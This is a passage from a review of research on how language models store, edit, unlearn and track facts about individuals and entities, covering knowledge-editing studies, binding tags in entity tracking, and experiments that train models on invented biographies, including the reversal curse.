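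| Percentage correct | Unedited model | ROME | New kind stated in the prompt | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The new kind itself | 3 | 78 | 100 | not tested |
| Properties that should change | 14 | 43 | 47 | 86 |
| Properties that should stay the same | 78 | 76 | 91 | 91 |

ROME edits led the model to update properties, but only half as often as people did. Stating the new kind in the prompt worked little better, so the editing method is not the main reason for this gap. Llama 2 7B classified the cobra as a dog every time but still gave it the wrong properties in more than half the cases. Newer models might do much better, since the best of those Kirkpatrick and Sterken tested were good at inferring what a member of a kind is like.

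*TAXI* also uses kinds, such as cobras and Labradors, rather than individuals, so it shows how well a narrow kind inherits properties from a broader one. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) includes some individuals, such as Tokyo. Changing Tokyo's country from Japan to France should also change its region to Western Europe, whereas changing its country to China should leave its region as Eastern Asia. Success depended on the model and the subject area. Countries and continents are places that contain Tokyo rather than kinds of thing, but the model has to make a similar inference.

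Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) worked in the opposite direction in *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, changing the definitions of kinds and testing the effect on their instances. Their dataset, ConceptEdit, replaces the definitions of 452 kinds with those of other kinds. For example, a model might be edited to define a publisher as a very tall building, then asked whether Victoria University Press is a publisher. The main measure is how many instances the model stops classifying as members of the kind.

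The answers for most instances did not change. With Llama 2 7B Chat, ROME and MEMIT each changed the answers for about a third of the instances. With Mistral 7B, ROME changed 11 percent and MEMIT about 16 percent. After ordinary training, both models could predict each next word piece of the new definitions almost without error. When Llama 2 7B Chat wrote out the definitions, 366 of the 452 were closer to the new version and 71 to the old one. Yet this training changed the answers for fewer than one percent of the instances in either model. Putting the new definition in the prompt changed at most four percent in these two models.

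Wang and colleagues treat this as poor performance, but they report no human results, and it isn't obvious what a person should say. Somebody who hears that "publisher" now means a very tall building could conclude that Victoria University Press is no longer a publisher, or keep using the word in the old way. The results still suggest that models rarely classify something by checking it against a definition. More likely, they store the fact that Victoria University Press is a publisher with their representation of the press. This would be reasonable for a model that keeps individuals separate from kinds, and it would protect the model's information about a particular publisher from a mistake about publishers in general.

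Stored facts about kinds also affect one another. In *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models* (2023), adding one feature to an everyday kind, such as olives or airplanes, greatly increased the probability of all the features that tend to go with that feature. Similarly, GPT-2 XL connected an individual, Curie, with vaccines after an edit that mentioned only medicine.

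Models therefore use defaults, though the small ones tested here apply them unreliably. There is less evidence about exceptions. A proper test would teach a model that one particular dog has three legs, then check whether it still predicts that this dog is hairy and that other dogs have four legs. The neighborhood scores suggest that a careful edit would not change the model's answers about other dogs. The losses Cohen and colleagues found suggest that the edit would be more likely to damage the model's other knowledge about the three-legged dog.

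### Whether editing reveals where a fact was stored

Meng and colleagues took ROME's success as support for their view that facts about a subject are stored in the middle feed-forward layers. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For each fact, they compared how strongly causal tracing pointed to a layer with how well ROME worked there. The two measures were almost unrelated, and at the layer that ROME normally edits, the relationship was slightly negative. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results explained another 0.1 percent. ROME succeeded more than 96 percent of the time at every layer they tried except the last, including layers where tracing found little sign of the fact.

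Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". Each layer adds to the output of earlier layers, so a strong enough change in one layer can override information from the others. They still think causal tracing shows where a model carries information about a fact, but they treat the best place to intervene as a separate question.

Wang and Veitch (2025) took the objection further in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*. To make a model based on Llama 7B answer more truthfully, they looked for the best possible edits to 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, the parallel units within attention layers. Editing heads that seemed to encode truthfulness worked about as well as training the whole model, but so did editing heads chosen at random. Of 24 randomly chosen heads, five were each enough on their own. Truthfulness affects every answer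 a model gives, so it may be easier to influence from anywhere in the model than one person's profession is. Even so, the result shows that a successful edit can prove little about location.

The objection matters more for which layer contains facts than for whether they belong to individuals. After the edit to Curie, the model still described Millikan as an astronomer, regardless of which layer originally stored Curie's field. But a related problem applies to both questions, because a successful edit shows that a model's weights can hold a separate fact about one person, not that training had stored the original fact in the same way.

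In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), Guo, Syed and colleagues come closer to testing the original facts. They changed the sports of 16 or 64 athletes in three models with between seven and nine billion weights. In one version, they trained only the feed-forward layers in which an athlete's sport first becomes readable from the hidden states. In others, they trained parts chosen by causal tracing, or the whole model. Only the first version's edits carried over well to multiple-choice questions, where they beat the alternatives by more than 40 percentage points.

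Guo and colleagues then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. One athlete's sport is little help in guessing another's, so a model that recovers the sports of the second half must have kept them all along. Retraining brought back as much as 63 percent of the supposedly lost facts after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20 percent after edits to the lookup layers. Probes also found the true sports almost perfectly preserved in the early layers after the tracing-based edits, which had mostly changed how the model turned stored facts into answers.

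Where an edit is made therefore matters if researchers choose the location by tracing how a model looks up a fact, and not just by measuring which parts affect the answer. The experiment also shows that a model can give a new answer about an athlete while keeping the old fact. Together with the neighborhood scores, these results suggest that editing can change a fact about one person with little effect on facts about others, at least for one edit or a few dozen. It is much harder to change one fact about a person without disturbing other facts about them.

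### Removing a person

Someone might want to remove everything about them from a model, not just correct one fact. Researchers call this unlearning. It requires deleting all the information about that person while keeping the information about similar people.

The nearest thing to a switch for one person is the Obama neuron that Yona and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-7B. But reversing its output only blocks access to the facts while the model is running and leaves the other weights unchanged. That might not be enough to remove the facts, since Guo and colleagues' retraining experiment shows that a model can keep facts it no longer outputs.

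Guo and colleagues also tried replacing the sport of every basketball player with golf. Retraining the model on the correct sport for half the players quickly restored basketball for the rest, but the model could have learned that players in this group play basketball rather than recovered what it had stored about each one. In an unlearning test that uses many similar people, a guess based on their category can therefore look like a recovered memory of an individual.

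Facts about one person can also be facts about others. *ThinkEval* proposes counting a fact as fully edited only if nobody can deduce it from the model's remaining knowledge within a chosen number of steps. By that standard, removing Prince's siblings from his own record would not be enough if the model still stored the fact that Tyka Nelson's brother was Prince. Models can store the two directions of a relationship separately, so removing Prince completely would also require finding and changing his sister's record, which would delete a true fact about her.

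## How models follow entities within a text

What a model has stored about Prince or Pierre Curie is no help when it reads about someone for the first time and has only the text to go on. Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, introduced the task with numbered boxes that Tang and colleagues later used to study this situation. A short example runs as follows:

- Start: Box 0 has an apple, Box 1 a peach, and Box 2 a clock and a jar. Boxes 3 to 6 have one object each.
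- Put: a watch goes into Box 1.
- Remove: the jar comes out of Box 2.
- Move: the apple goes from Box 0 to Box 1.
- Question: what does Box 1 contain?

The right answer is the peach, the watch and the apple. The full task has seven boxes, up to three objects in each, and up to 12 operations.

Kim and Schuster wanted to rule out shortcuts that had made earlier results look better than they were. In one earlier experiment, a probe read the contents of seven beakers from a model's hidden states with about 75 percent accuracy. But most of the beakers either never changed or ended up empty, and on the remaining 12 percent of cases the probe was right only 3 percent of the time. Kim and Schuster therefore reported accuracy by the number of operations that affected each box. GPT-3 mostly repeated what had been in the box at the start. GPT-3.5 did better, listing the contents correctly more than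 a quarter of the time even after seven changes. One likely reason is its training on computer code, which *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) later studied in open models.

### Tags for order

Before a model can follow any changes, it has to link each object to the right box, which researchers call binding. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models do this with a kind of tag. The peach and Box 1 form the second pair in the example, so their hidden states both contain the tag for the second pair. The hidden state at each word is roughly a sum:

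hidden state at "peach" = vector for the word "peach" + tag for the second pair

When the question mentions Box 1, the model looks for an object with a matching tag.

Feng and Steinhardt tested this mainly on texts about people, such as one stating that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They estimated the difference between the first and second tags by averaging over many such texts. They then swapped the two countries' tags inside LLaMA 30B without changing the text. The model placed Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris, and its accuracy fell from at least 99 percent to at most 3 percent. Swapping the names' tags had the same effect. Swapping both sets brought accuracy back to at least 97 percent, as expected if only the match between tags matters. Random changes of the same size had no effect.

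The tags are fairly general. Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags in texts about three people and their countries with tags from texts about fruit, and the model still answered correctly 80 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. With tags from short biographies, it answered correctly only 47 percent of the time. Changing the model's information about a word's position in the text made little difference, so a tag is more than a position. But models confuse tags that are too similar, and Feng and Steinhardt found a question-answering task in which the model used a different method.

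Two later studies traced how a model uses the tags. The first, *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024), tested Llama 7B on text that described the contents of seven boxes, with no operations that changed them. It identified 72 attention heads that together matched the full model's accuracy of 66 percent. Some of these heads find the earlier mention of the box being asked about, and others pass its place in the order to the end of the text. A last group uses that place to find the object and copy its name. Versions of the model with extra training on arithmetic reached 82 percent, mostly with the same heads.

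The second study, *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025), shows that a model can represent an answer by its place in the order before it retrieves the word itself. In one of the stories used, Bob fills one container with beer and then Carla fills another with coffee. When asked what Carla thinks is in her container, Llama 3 70B answers "coffee". The researchers then took the model's hidden state at the end of a second story, where the correct answer was "tea" and the tea came first, and transplanted it into the first story. When they took it from a layer after the 56th, the model answered "tea". When they took it from layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. At that stage the hidden state must have contained something like "the first drink", which in Bob and Carla's story was beer.

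This method suits a model that reads from left to right. While reading about Box 1, it can't predict which box the question will be about, so it marks everything and retrieves what it needs later.

### When order is not enough

Prakash and colleagues worked with two characters or seven boxes. With longer lists, retrieving an object by its place in the order becomes unreliable. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested nine models with 2 billion to 72 billion weights on lists of up to 20 pairs, and found that the models combine three ways of retrieving an object.

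They separated the three by transplanting hidden states between texts in which each mechanism would produce a different answer. In terms of the boxes, suppose that one text lists Box 0 with an apple, Box 1 with a peach, Box 2 with a clock and Box 3 with a television. The other text lists Box 1 with an apple, Box 0 with a clock, Box 2 with a peach and Box 3 with a television, and asks about Box 0. The researchers take the hidden state at the end of the second text and insert it into the first:

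- The positional mechanism returns the peach, because Box 0 came second in the other text and the peach comes second in this one.
- The lexical mechanism looks up the name "Box 0" and returns the apple.
- The reflexive mechanism points directly at the answer word from the other text, and returns the clock.

For the first and last pairs on the list, the models relied almost entirely on position. In the middle of a list of 20, position explained only about 20 percent of the answers by Gemma 2 2B, and many of the others were objects from neighboring pairs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues summed up the combination in a formula for the score of each object *i* on the list:

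score(i) = w₁ × N(i; p, σ²) + w₂ × [i = l] + w₃ × [i = r]

Here p, l and r are the places that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms pick out, and the weights come from fitting the formula to the model's behavior. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. N is a bell curve centered on p, so neighboring objects also get part of the positional score. Its width, σ, is greatest toward the middle of the list. The formula's predictions scored 0.95 against the model's actual probabilities, where 1 is a perfect match. A formula that used only the exact position scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating every object as equally likely.

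The other two mechanisms have weaknesses too. In "the peach is in Box 1", the model reads "peach" before "Box 1", so the hidden state at "peach" can't contain the box's name, which the lexical mechanism searches for. The model then relies more on the reflexive pointer, which works only if the word it points to is in the text. Adding filler sentences between the pairs weakened the lexical mechanism. With about 10,000 word pieces of filler, the positional signal also nearly disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first pair. This may help explain why models often overlook information in the middle of long documents.

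### Following changes

These experiments all kept the contents of the boxes fixed. Tang and colleagues studied what happens when the contents change, mainly in CodeLlama 13B and Llama 3.1 70B. A model might keep a running record of what is in every box. After reading that the watch went into Box 1, for example, it would have a state representing a peach and a watch in Box 1, along with the contents of the other boxes. They looked for such a record with 100 probes, one for each object that could appear. Each probe predicted which box its object was in, if any, from the hidden state at the end of the text.

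In CodeLlama, these probes were right less than 30 percent of the time for objects mentioned in the text, where guessing would score about 12 percent. A second set of probes only had to determine whether an object was in the box the question was about, and they were right almost 90 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. So when the question is about Box 1, the model has a usable representation of what is in Box 1 but not of where everything else is. Probing before the question, at the end of the last operation, worked no better, which suggests that the model didn't have a full record that it discarded on reading the question.

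The model seems to gather the statements about Box 1 in parallel, taking the peach from the opening description, the watch from the put sentence and the apple from the move sentence. If it instead worked through the changes in order after reading the question, one or more layers at a time, probes should find the peach alone in early layers, the peach and the watch in later ones, and all three objects at the end. Tang and colleagues found no such sequence. The box's earlier contents were most readable in about the same layers as its final contents, though less clearly.

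The low probe scores do not prove that there is no running record, because a probe can miss information that a model stores in a more complicated form. CodeLlama is also poor at the full task, so it may not show how a competent model works. With two solved examples in the prompt, it lists a box's contents exactly right only about 16 percent of the time after one change. In the same setting, Llama 3.1 70B is right 91 percent of the time after one change and 57 percent after seven. The probes gave the same pattern in Llama, so the absence of a running record is probably not just a result of CodeLlama's poor performance.

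### How a model removes an object

The model handles putting the watch into Box 1 much as it handles the opening description. It uses partly different attention heads to bind the watch, but passes the watch's place in the order to the end of the text in the same form. Removing the jar is harder to explain, because the model has to avoid a word it has just read. Reading "remove the jar" tends to raise the scores of the objects in the text, but the jar's score rises less than the others, so the jar drops in the ranking.

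Tang and colleagues found that hidden states in the remove sentence contain a tag marking the object as removed. Probes could read the tag both at the word "jar" and at the box number. Erasing it only at the box number changed nothing, but erasing it only at "jar" in an early layer often made the model list the jar again. The tag that affects the answer is therefore attached to the word "jar" and is not limited to the jar in Box 2. Moving the apple seems to combine a removal tag on the apple with a mark at Box 1, and the mark presumably outweighs the tag when the question is about Box 1. Tang and colleagues did not find the rest of the mechanism behind removal.

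In the original task, a tag that suppresses the jar everywhere causes no errors, because there is never more than one jar. Tang and colleagues predicted that it would cause errors in three other situations, and wrote 300 texts for each. The table describes each situation using the jar as an example and shows how often each model wrongly left the object out. The last two columns show how often erasing the tag corrected the error.

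| Situation | CodeLlama 13B | Llama 3.1 70B | Corrected, CodeLlama | Corrected, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text removes the jar from Box 0, but the jar is in Box 2 | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Boxes 0 and 2 each have a jar, and the text removes the one in Box 0 | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| The text removes the jar from Box 2, then puts it in Box 0 | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

The prediction held in all three situations for CodeLlama and in the first two for Llama. The errors in the first row are partly excusable, since someone who reads that a jar was removed from a box with no jar might conclude that the writer got the number wrong. The second row is better evidence because the text is clear, and Llama still lost the wrong jar more than a quarter of the time.

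The corrections support the explanation, because erasing one tag at one layer would not bring the jar back if the model had failed for some unrelated reason. They worked least well on CodeLlama when the jar came back after its removal. In that case the model also has to get the order of two events right, which erasing a tag does not help with. (Llama's 50 percent in the last row means little, since it made only about three such errors.)

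### Swapping two boxes

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied a different change, a swap. For example, Box R has a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy, and the text then swaps the contents of R and S. A model asked about Box R should answer "sock", but collecting every statement about Box R would not be enough, because no sentence mentions the sock and Box R together.

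Oh and Demberg transplanted hidden states and attention patterns in two Gemma and two Llama models and found that the models keep the original links, with the rabbit still bound to Box R and the sock to Box S. To answer a question about Box R, the model finds that box's tag, exchanges it for the tag for Box S, and retrieves the sock from the sentence that first mentioned it. In Gemma 2 9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to answer correctly 89 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for random sets of 38 heads. Giving one group of heads the attention pattern from a text that listed the boxes in a different order made the model favor the rabbit, which shows that this group selects where to look.

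As Oh and Demberg note, the two studies agree on the main point. Neither found an updated representation of the boxes' contents after a change, and in both the model worked out most of the answer after reading the question. The agreement makes the finding somewhat more credible because Tang and colleagues relied mainly on probes at this stage, while Oh and Demberg used interventions on mostly different models. A swap requires the model to go from Box R to Box S and then to the sock, so a model can take at least one extra step during retrieval. Tang and colleagues' texts rarely required this because they always named the object that moved. Oh and Demberg tested only swaps, so their results neither support nor contradict the removal tag. The details also varied between models, with Llama relying less than Gemma on matching tags between the question and the earlier text.

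### Order tags compared with object files

Order tags identify things in a text much as object files identify things people can see. Both keep a thing's identity separate from its properties. The tag for the second pair is the same whether that pair is a peach and a box or Bob and Thailand. In this way a tag is like the arbitrary numbers in Marcus's records, except that it lasts only as long as the text.

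An object file stays with an object as it moves, whereas an order tag belongs to a mention. When a later sentence puts the watch in Box 1, the watch gets its own place in the order, and the label "Box 1" connects this statement to the earlier one. The model therefore has several tagged statements about Box 1 rather than the single record an object file would be.

An object file also changes as events happen, whether or not anybody asks about the object. The models leave old statements unchanged and work out the consequences when a question requires them. This takes no extra work if there is one question at the end, but with many questions the model has to gather the evidence again for each box.

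Models can handle many more items at once than people, who can keep only a few object files open. The models that Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested could often retrieve the right object from 20 pairs. There is no sharp limit, but as the number of items grows, models more easily confuse those in the middle with their neighbors.

Object files do better with identical things, as Wynn showed with infants who kept count of dolls. Order tags could in principle also keep two jars apart, since each jar is mentioned at a different point. But the removal tag attaches to the word, and the lexical and reflexive mechanisms also depend on words, so all three may have trouble when two things share a name. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested only distinct entities, so their results do not cover this case.

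Kim and Schuster came closer to testing this by including two objects of the same kind, a big brain and a small brain. Their texts left out the adjective whenever a box held only one brain, so "the brain in Box 1" could mean either brain, depending on earlier events in the text. GPT-3.5 did better than a baseline that picked from the objects mentioned with the box, but its advantage shrank quickly as the number of operations grew. T5, a smaller model, was nearly perfect on the ordinary task after being trained on it. When the two brains were added, almost all its mistakes were on sentences whose meaning depended on what was already in the box.

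### Answering at once and writing out the steps

All these results concern models that answer immediately. Such a model must combine everything it has read within a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps can depend on one another. A text that always names the object being moved requires few dependent steps. *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking* (2024) used a harder version, in which the text describes moves without naming the objects and each object moves more often. Following an object then requires working through every earlier move in order, which is difficult for a standard transformer.

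Writing out intermediate steps removes much of this limit. If the model writes "Box 1: peach, watch" after the put sentence, that line becomes part of the text, and the model only has to read it and add the apple in the next step. The probes could also detect a removal tag at the box number, but the tag became fainter as the list of operations grew. Tang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that working in short steps might let the model use the tag before it fades.

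They compared prompts that asked for one box with prompts that asked for every box. With two solved examples, CodeLlama's accuracy on boxes that had changed twice rose from 12 to 38 percent when it listed every box. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy rose from 67 to 77 percent after six changes but fell from 69 to 64 percent after five. Kim and Schuster had also found that GPT models did better when they listed every box. These lists give only the final contents, not a step-by-step record, so the results are only weak evidence about written reasoning.

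When a model writes down the contents after every change, it produces the running record that Tang and colleagues could not find in its hidden states. It can also give two identical jars different labels, such as "jar A" and "jar B", and remove only one. However, a mistake in one line of the record will carry over into later ones.

### Scores on ordinary stories

Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, compared models with 48 people using short stories about someone tidying a room, a more natural reading test than boxes and numbers. In a typical story, Mia puts a pen in a box, moves a coin from a drawer to a basket, finds a wallet there and puts the wallet in the box. The question is where one of the objects ended up.

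People answered 87 percent of the simplest questions correctly and 65 percent of the hardest ones they saw. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B stayed close to 100 percent at every level, although they were instructed to answer with a single word and no reasoning. Replacing the objects with made-up words or unlikely objects, such as a volcano, changed the models' accuracy by no more than three percentage points, so they were not guessing based on where things are usually kept, such as keys in drawers.

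The comparison favors the models, because people had to answer from memory after at most 40 seconds of reading, while a transformer can look back at any earlier word. Kim and Schuster had argued that a fair comparison would let people reread the text. The stories are also easier than the box task in one respect, because in the published examples the right answer is always the last place where the text puts the object. A model can therefore succeed by finding the last relevant sentence.

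Drożdż and Heilbron also report that Pythia 410M, a tiny model by current standards, matched people when it only had to choose between two continuations of a story. In several of the published examples, however, the wrong continuation takes the object from a container the story had not mentioned, so a model could choose correctly just by preferring words that had already appeared.

Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 both date from 2024. Today's best models are far more capable and can reason in writing before they answer, so they would probably handle these stories easily and make fewer mistakes with the boxes. Longer texts with unnamed or identical objects would test them better.

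### Distinctness and persistence

Models do fairly well on persistence. Their answers about Box 1 change as its contents change, and they keep treating it as the same box, even though they seem to reconstruct its contents for each question. But the box has the same number throughout, so a model that only matched labels would do just as well as one that followed the box. In a stricter test, someone in the text would change the number on Box 1 to 9, and the model would later have to say what Box 9 contains.

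There is good evidence that models keep entities distinct when their names differ, but poor evidence that they do so when entities share a name. Swapping the tags on Alice's and Bob's countries reverses the model's answers so cleanly that it must be representing the two pairs separately. But in 27 percent of the texts with duplicate objects, Llama 3.1 70B omitted an object it should have kept, and erasing a single tag usually brought it back. Similarly, if an article mentioned two men called Smith, one of whom leaves the company, a tag attached to the word "Smith" could make a model leave both men off a list of employees, though the box experiments do not show that this would happen.

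## Models trained on invented people

Following boxes through a text doesn't require lasting knowledge of them. To test whether training can store separate facts about separate individuals, researchers write biographies of invented people and train models on them. They choose each person's birthplace, employer and other details at random, so nobody could infer one fact about a person from another or from the name.

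A model can guess Astrid Lindgren's birthplace from her name, so a correct answer doesn't show that it has stored the fact. Training on invented people removes that doubt. If a model correctly places the invented Anya Briar Forger in Princeton, New Jersey, it has either stored that fact about her or made a lucky guess, and the researchers know the odds of guessing correctly. They also know how often the training text mentions her and in what words.

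### Reciting a biography without knowing the person

The best-known data of this kind come from Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*. They invented 100,000 people, each with a unique full name, a birth date, one of 200 American birth cities, one of 300 universities, one of 100 majors and one of 263 employers. A sixth fact, the city where the person works, is not independent of the others because the employer determines it. They trained a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 on six-sentence biographies, then trained it further on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on questions about the other half.

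When the training data had only one biography of each person, always with the facts in the same order, the model could recite the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7 percent of the questions correctly. It did best on birth dates, which came straight after the name. Even a model five times as large that had read each biography 1,350 times failed. With five biographies of each person, worded differently and with the sentences in different orders, accuracy rose to 96.6 percent.

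Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to find out why. In the model trained on single biographies, a probe could predict a person's employer with only about 2 percent accuracy until just before the employer's name appeared in the text, when accuracy jumped to nearly 100 percent. The model had apparently learned something like "a person born on October 2, 1996 who studied communications at MIT works at Meta", which attached the employer to a description that fit Anya, so her name alone could not retrieve it. In the model trained on varied biographies, probes could predict all six facts as soon as the model had processed the name.

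Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, found the same effect with another set of 120,000 invented people. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model of a more recent design, got 83.4 percent of the facts exactly right in unfamiliar sentences after training on five biographies per person, but 2.9 percent after training on one. They explain this with a mathematical analysis of a one-layer transformer, in which attention favors the words that narrow down the answer most. Extra biographies pair each wording with a wider range of answers, so the wording narrows down the answer less and attention shifts to the name.

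However, not everyone needs several biographies. When Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each, accuracy on people who still had only one rose from 4.4 to 86.8 percent. The model seems to have learned from the celebrities to store facts under a name, and then did so for everyone. When each person had a single biography, mixing questions and answers about half of the people into the original training also worked, giving 86.6 percent accuracy on the other half. Something in training probably has to make the name useful on its own, and varied biographies are one way to do that.

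### The score of a model that knows nobody

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, followed this learning from the beginning. Their main measure was the loss, the quantity that training reduces:

loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the right answer)

Suppose there are 200 equally likely birth cities, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's data. If a model has learned which cities occur, but nothing about any person, the best it can do is give each city a probability of 1/200. Its loss is then ln 200, about 5.3, and its predictions are right 0.5 percent of the time. Zucchet and colleagues call the loss of such an ideal model the no-knowledge baseline. The table compares it with other cases.

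| What the model has to go on | Average loss | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Only which cities occur | 5.3 | 0.5% |
| A name that narrows the field to 20 cities | 3.0 | 5% |
| The individual's own birthplace | close to 0 | close to 100% |
| Nothing, but it gives one random city a probability of 90% | 7.6 | 0.5% |

When researchers assign birthplaces at random, a person's name gives no clue to their birthplace, so a model can beat the baseline only if it has learned something about particular people. Real names often do give a clue. A model that had learned that Lindgren is a Swedish name would easily beat 5.3 without having learned anything about Lindgren herself. The model in the last row is right as often as one that spreads its probability across many birthplaces, but its loss is much higher because its confidence is unjustified.

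Different models can also have the same average loss. A model that predicts the correct city with certainty for half of the people and guesses at random for the rest has a loss of about 2.65. So does a model that, for every person, divides its probability evenly among about 14 cities, including the correct one. Accuracy, which Zucchet and colleagues also reported, distinguishes the two, because it is about 50 percent for the first model and 7 percent for the second.

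### The population first, individuals later

Zucchet and colleagues' standard experiment used 64,000 people and a model with only 44 million weights. They made all six facts independent and put the person's full name in every sentence. The model trained on about 32 biographies of each person, each newly generated. They tested it on sentences that had not been used for that person in training, so repeating a memorized sentence would not help.

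The model very quickly learned how common each answer was across the whole population. Its score then stalled at the no-knowledge baseline, which is consistent with knowing these frequencies but nothing about any particular person. It began to learn facts about individuals only after the stall.

Zucchet and colleagues varied the number of people from 4,000 to 256,000, and the stall lengthened almost in proportion. With more people, each one comes up less often. The result therefore supports the idea that a model needs several examples about the same person before there is enough evidence that a fact belongs to that person and is not a random draw from the population.

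Infants seem to develop in roughly the opposite order, since they follow particular objects before they can use kinds such as duck and ball to count them. But infants can watch an object move, whereas the model has to learn from text alone to attend to names.

During the stall, the model was forming recall circuits, the patterns of attention that carry a fact from the name to the place where the model predicts the answer. Zucchet and colleagues tested whether the model stalled because it lacked these circuits. They saved one model's attention patterns at several points in training, then trained another model from the beginning while forcing it to use the saved patterns. The new model did not stall when it used patterns saved after the first model's stall.

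Attention patterns from the first 1,000 or so steps were worse than those of an untrained model. By then, attention had moved away from the name and toward the words that indicate which fact is coming, such as "was born in". This is enough for learning what birthplaces are like in general, but it slows learning about individuals. When the model gets a birthplace wrong, training can correct what it stores under the name only if attention connects the name to the answer.

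The circuits work for any name, so during the stall the model is learning a general way to look people up. The stall was shorter when some people appeared much more often than others, and Zucchet and colleagues think this partly explains why celebrities helped in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment. They also compare this uneven exposure to infancy, when a baby sees a few faces very often.

### Strangers and newcomers

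Soon after the model began to learn about individuals, it also began to give confident wrong answers about 16,000 people who were not in its training data. Its loss on these strangers rose above the no-knowledge baseline, as the last row of the table shows. It should have fallen back on what it had learned about the population, as it did during the stall. It was less confident about strangers than about people in its training data, so it still partly distinguished the two groups.

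One possible reason is that the name of a person not in the training data shares parts with names that are. If the model has learned facts about Anya Rose Forger and Anya Briar Stokes, the name Anya Briar Forger might partly retrieve facts about both. Zucchet and colleagues did not establish whose facts, if anyone's, a wrong answer came from.

Teaching the model about new people caused more damage. When Zucchet and colleagues took a trained model and trained it further only on new people, its performance on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. The collapse was worse when there were more new people. Including some biographies of the original people in the further training reduced the eventual loss of knowledge but did not prevent the initial drop.

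The attention patterns barely changed, so the damage was probably in the feed-forward layers. A small network with no attention showed the same collapse when it learned new pairs of keys and values. This is a failure of selective update. In Marcus's lottery simulation, a new fact about Esther spread to other people, whereas here the model lost facts about other people.

Further training on people who had appeared only rarely in the model's earlier training did not have this effect. In one experiment, it raised accuracy on them from about 50 percent to almost 70. The problem therefore seems to come from storing information about new people rather than from further training itself.

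### Learning that A is B, but not that B is A

In Zucchet and colleagues' biographies, the name always came before the fact. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, tested whether models could also go from the fact to the name. They trained GPT-3 further on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*", with 30 paraphrases of each. For another group, the description came before the name.

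After training on descriptions followed by names, the model could name the person from the description 96.7 percent of the time, but it could describe the person from the name only 0.1 percent of the time. For celebrities whose names came first in training, it gave the description from the name 50 percent of the time but never produced the name from the description. It gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. Paraphrases greatly improved the results in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, but they did not help here, where they all kept the original order.

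Berglund and colleagues found signs of the same problem with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33 percent of the time. For example, it correctly named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but failed to name him when asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. GPT-4's training may have made it less likely to answer questions about private individuals, but Llama models without such training showed the same pattern.

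This seems to happen because models learn to predict text from left to right. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that a sentence starting with Barrington's name trains the model to predict the film from the name, but not the name from the film. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) suggests that the problem was easy to miss because the web probably states the most common facts in both directions. Models can answer in either direction when the fact is in the prompt.

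The reversal curse shows, as the one-way edits to the Space Needle suggested, that the model does not store the link between a name and a description as a single fact that it can retrieve from either one. It does not show that the model lacks a separate record of Barrington. A printed phone book has a separate entry for each person, but it is nearly useless for finding out who a number belongs to.

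Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, traced the difficulty of reversing facts to names. In one setup, they gave each entity its own input vector instead of a name made up of word pieces. Ordinary transformers that had seen some entities' facts in both directions were then tested on reversing facts about others, and they usually ranked the right answer first or close to it. When Wang and Sun instead gave the entities two-part names, and let different entities share a first or last part, ordinary transformers got every reversed question wrong.

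Wang and Sun blame two problems. A model may represent an entity one way when it reads the name and another way when it predicts the name, so it fails to connect the two. Similar names also interfere with each other during training. If the model learns about entities a and b in the same step, its representation of a changes as follows:

change in a = η × [‖α‖² × (correction for a) + (α·β) × (correction for b)]

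Here α and β are the activations that the two names produce in a feed-forward layer, and η is the learning rate. If the names activate no units in common, α·β is 0 and only the correction for a remains. The more they overlap, the more learning about b changes a. Shared weights also caused the lottery result and the spread of ROME edits.

The success with separate vectors is weaker evidence that transformers can track individuals, because Wang and Sun had already picked the individuals out. Marcus made this objection to giving Felix a node of his own. But the comparison shows that transformers can learn to reverse a relation when the input identifies the individuals involved, so the hard part is working out which individual each name refers to.

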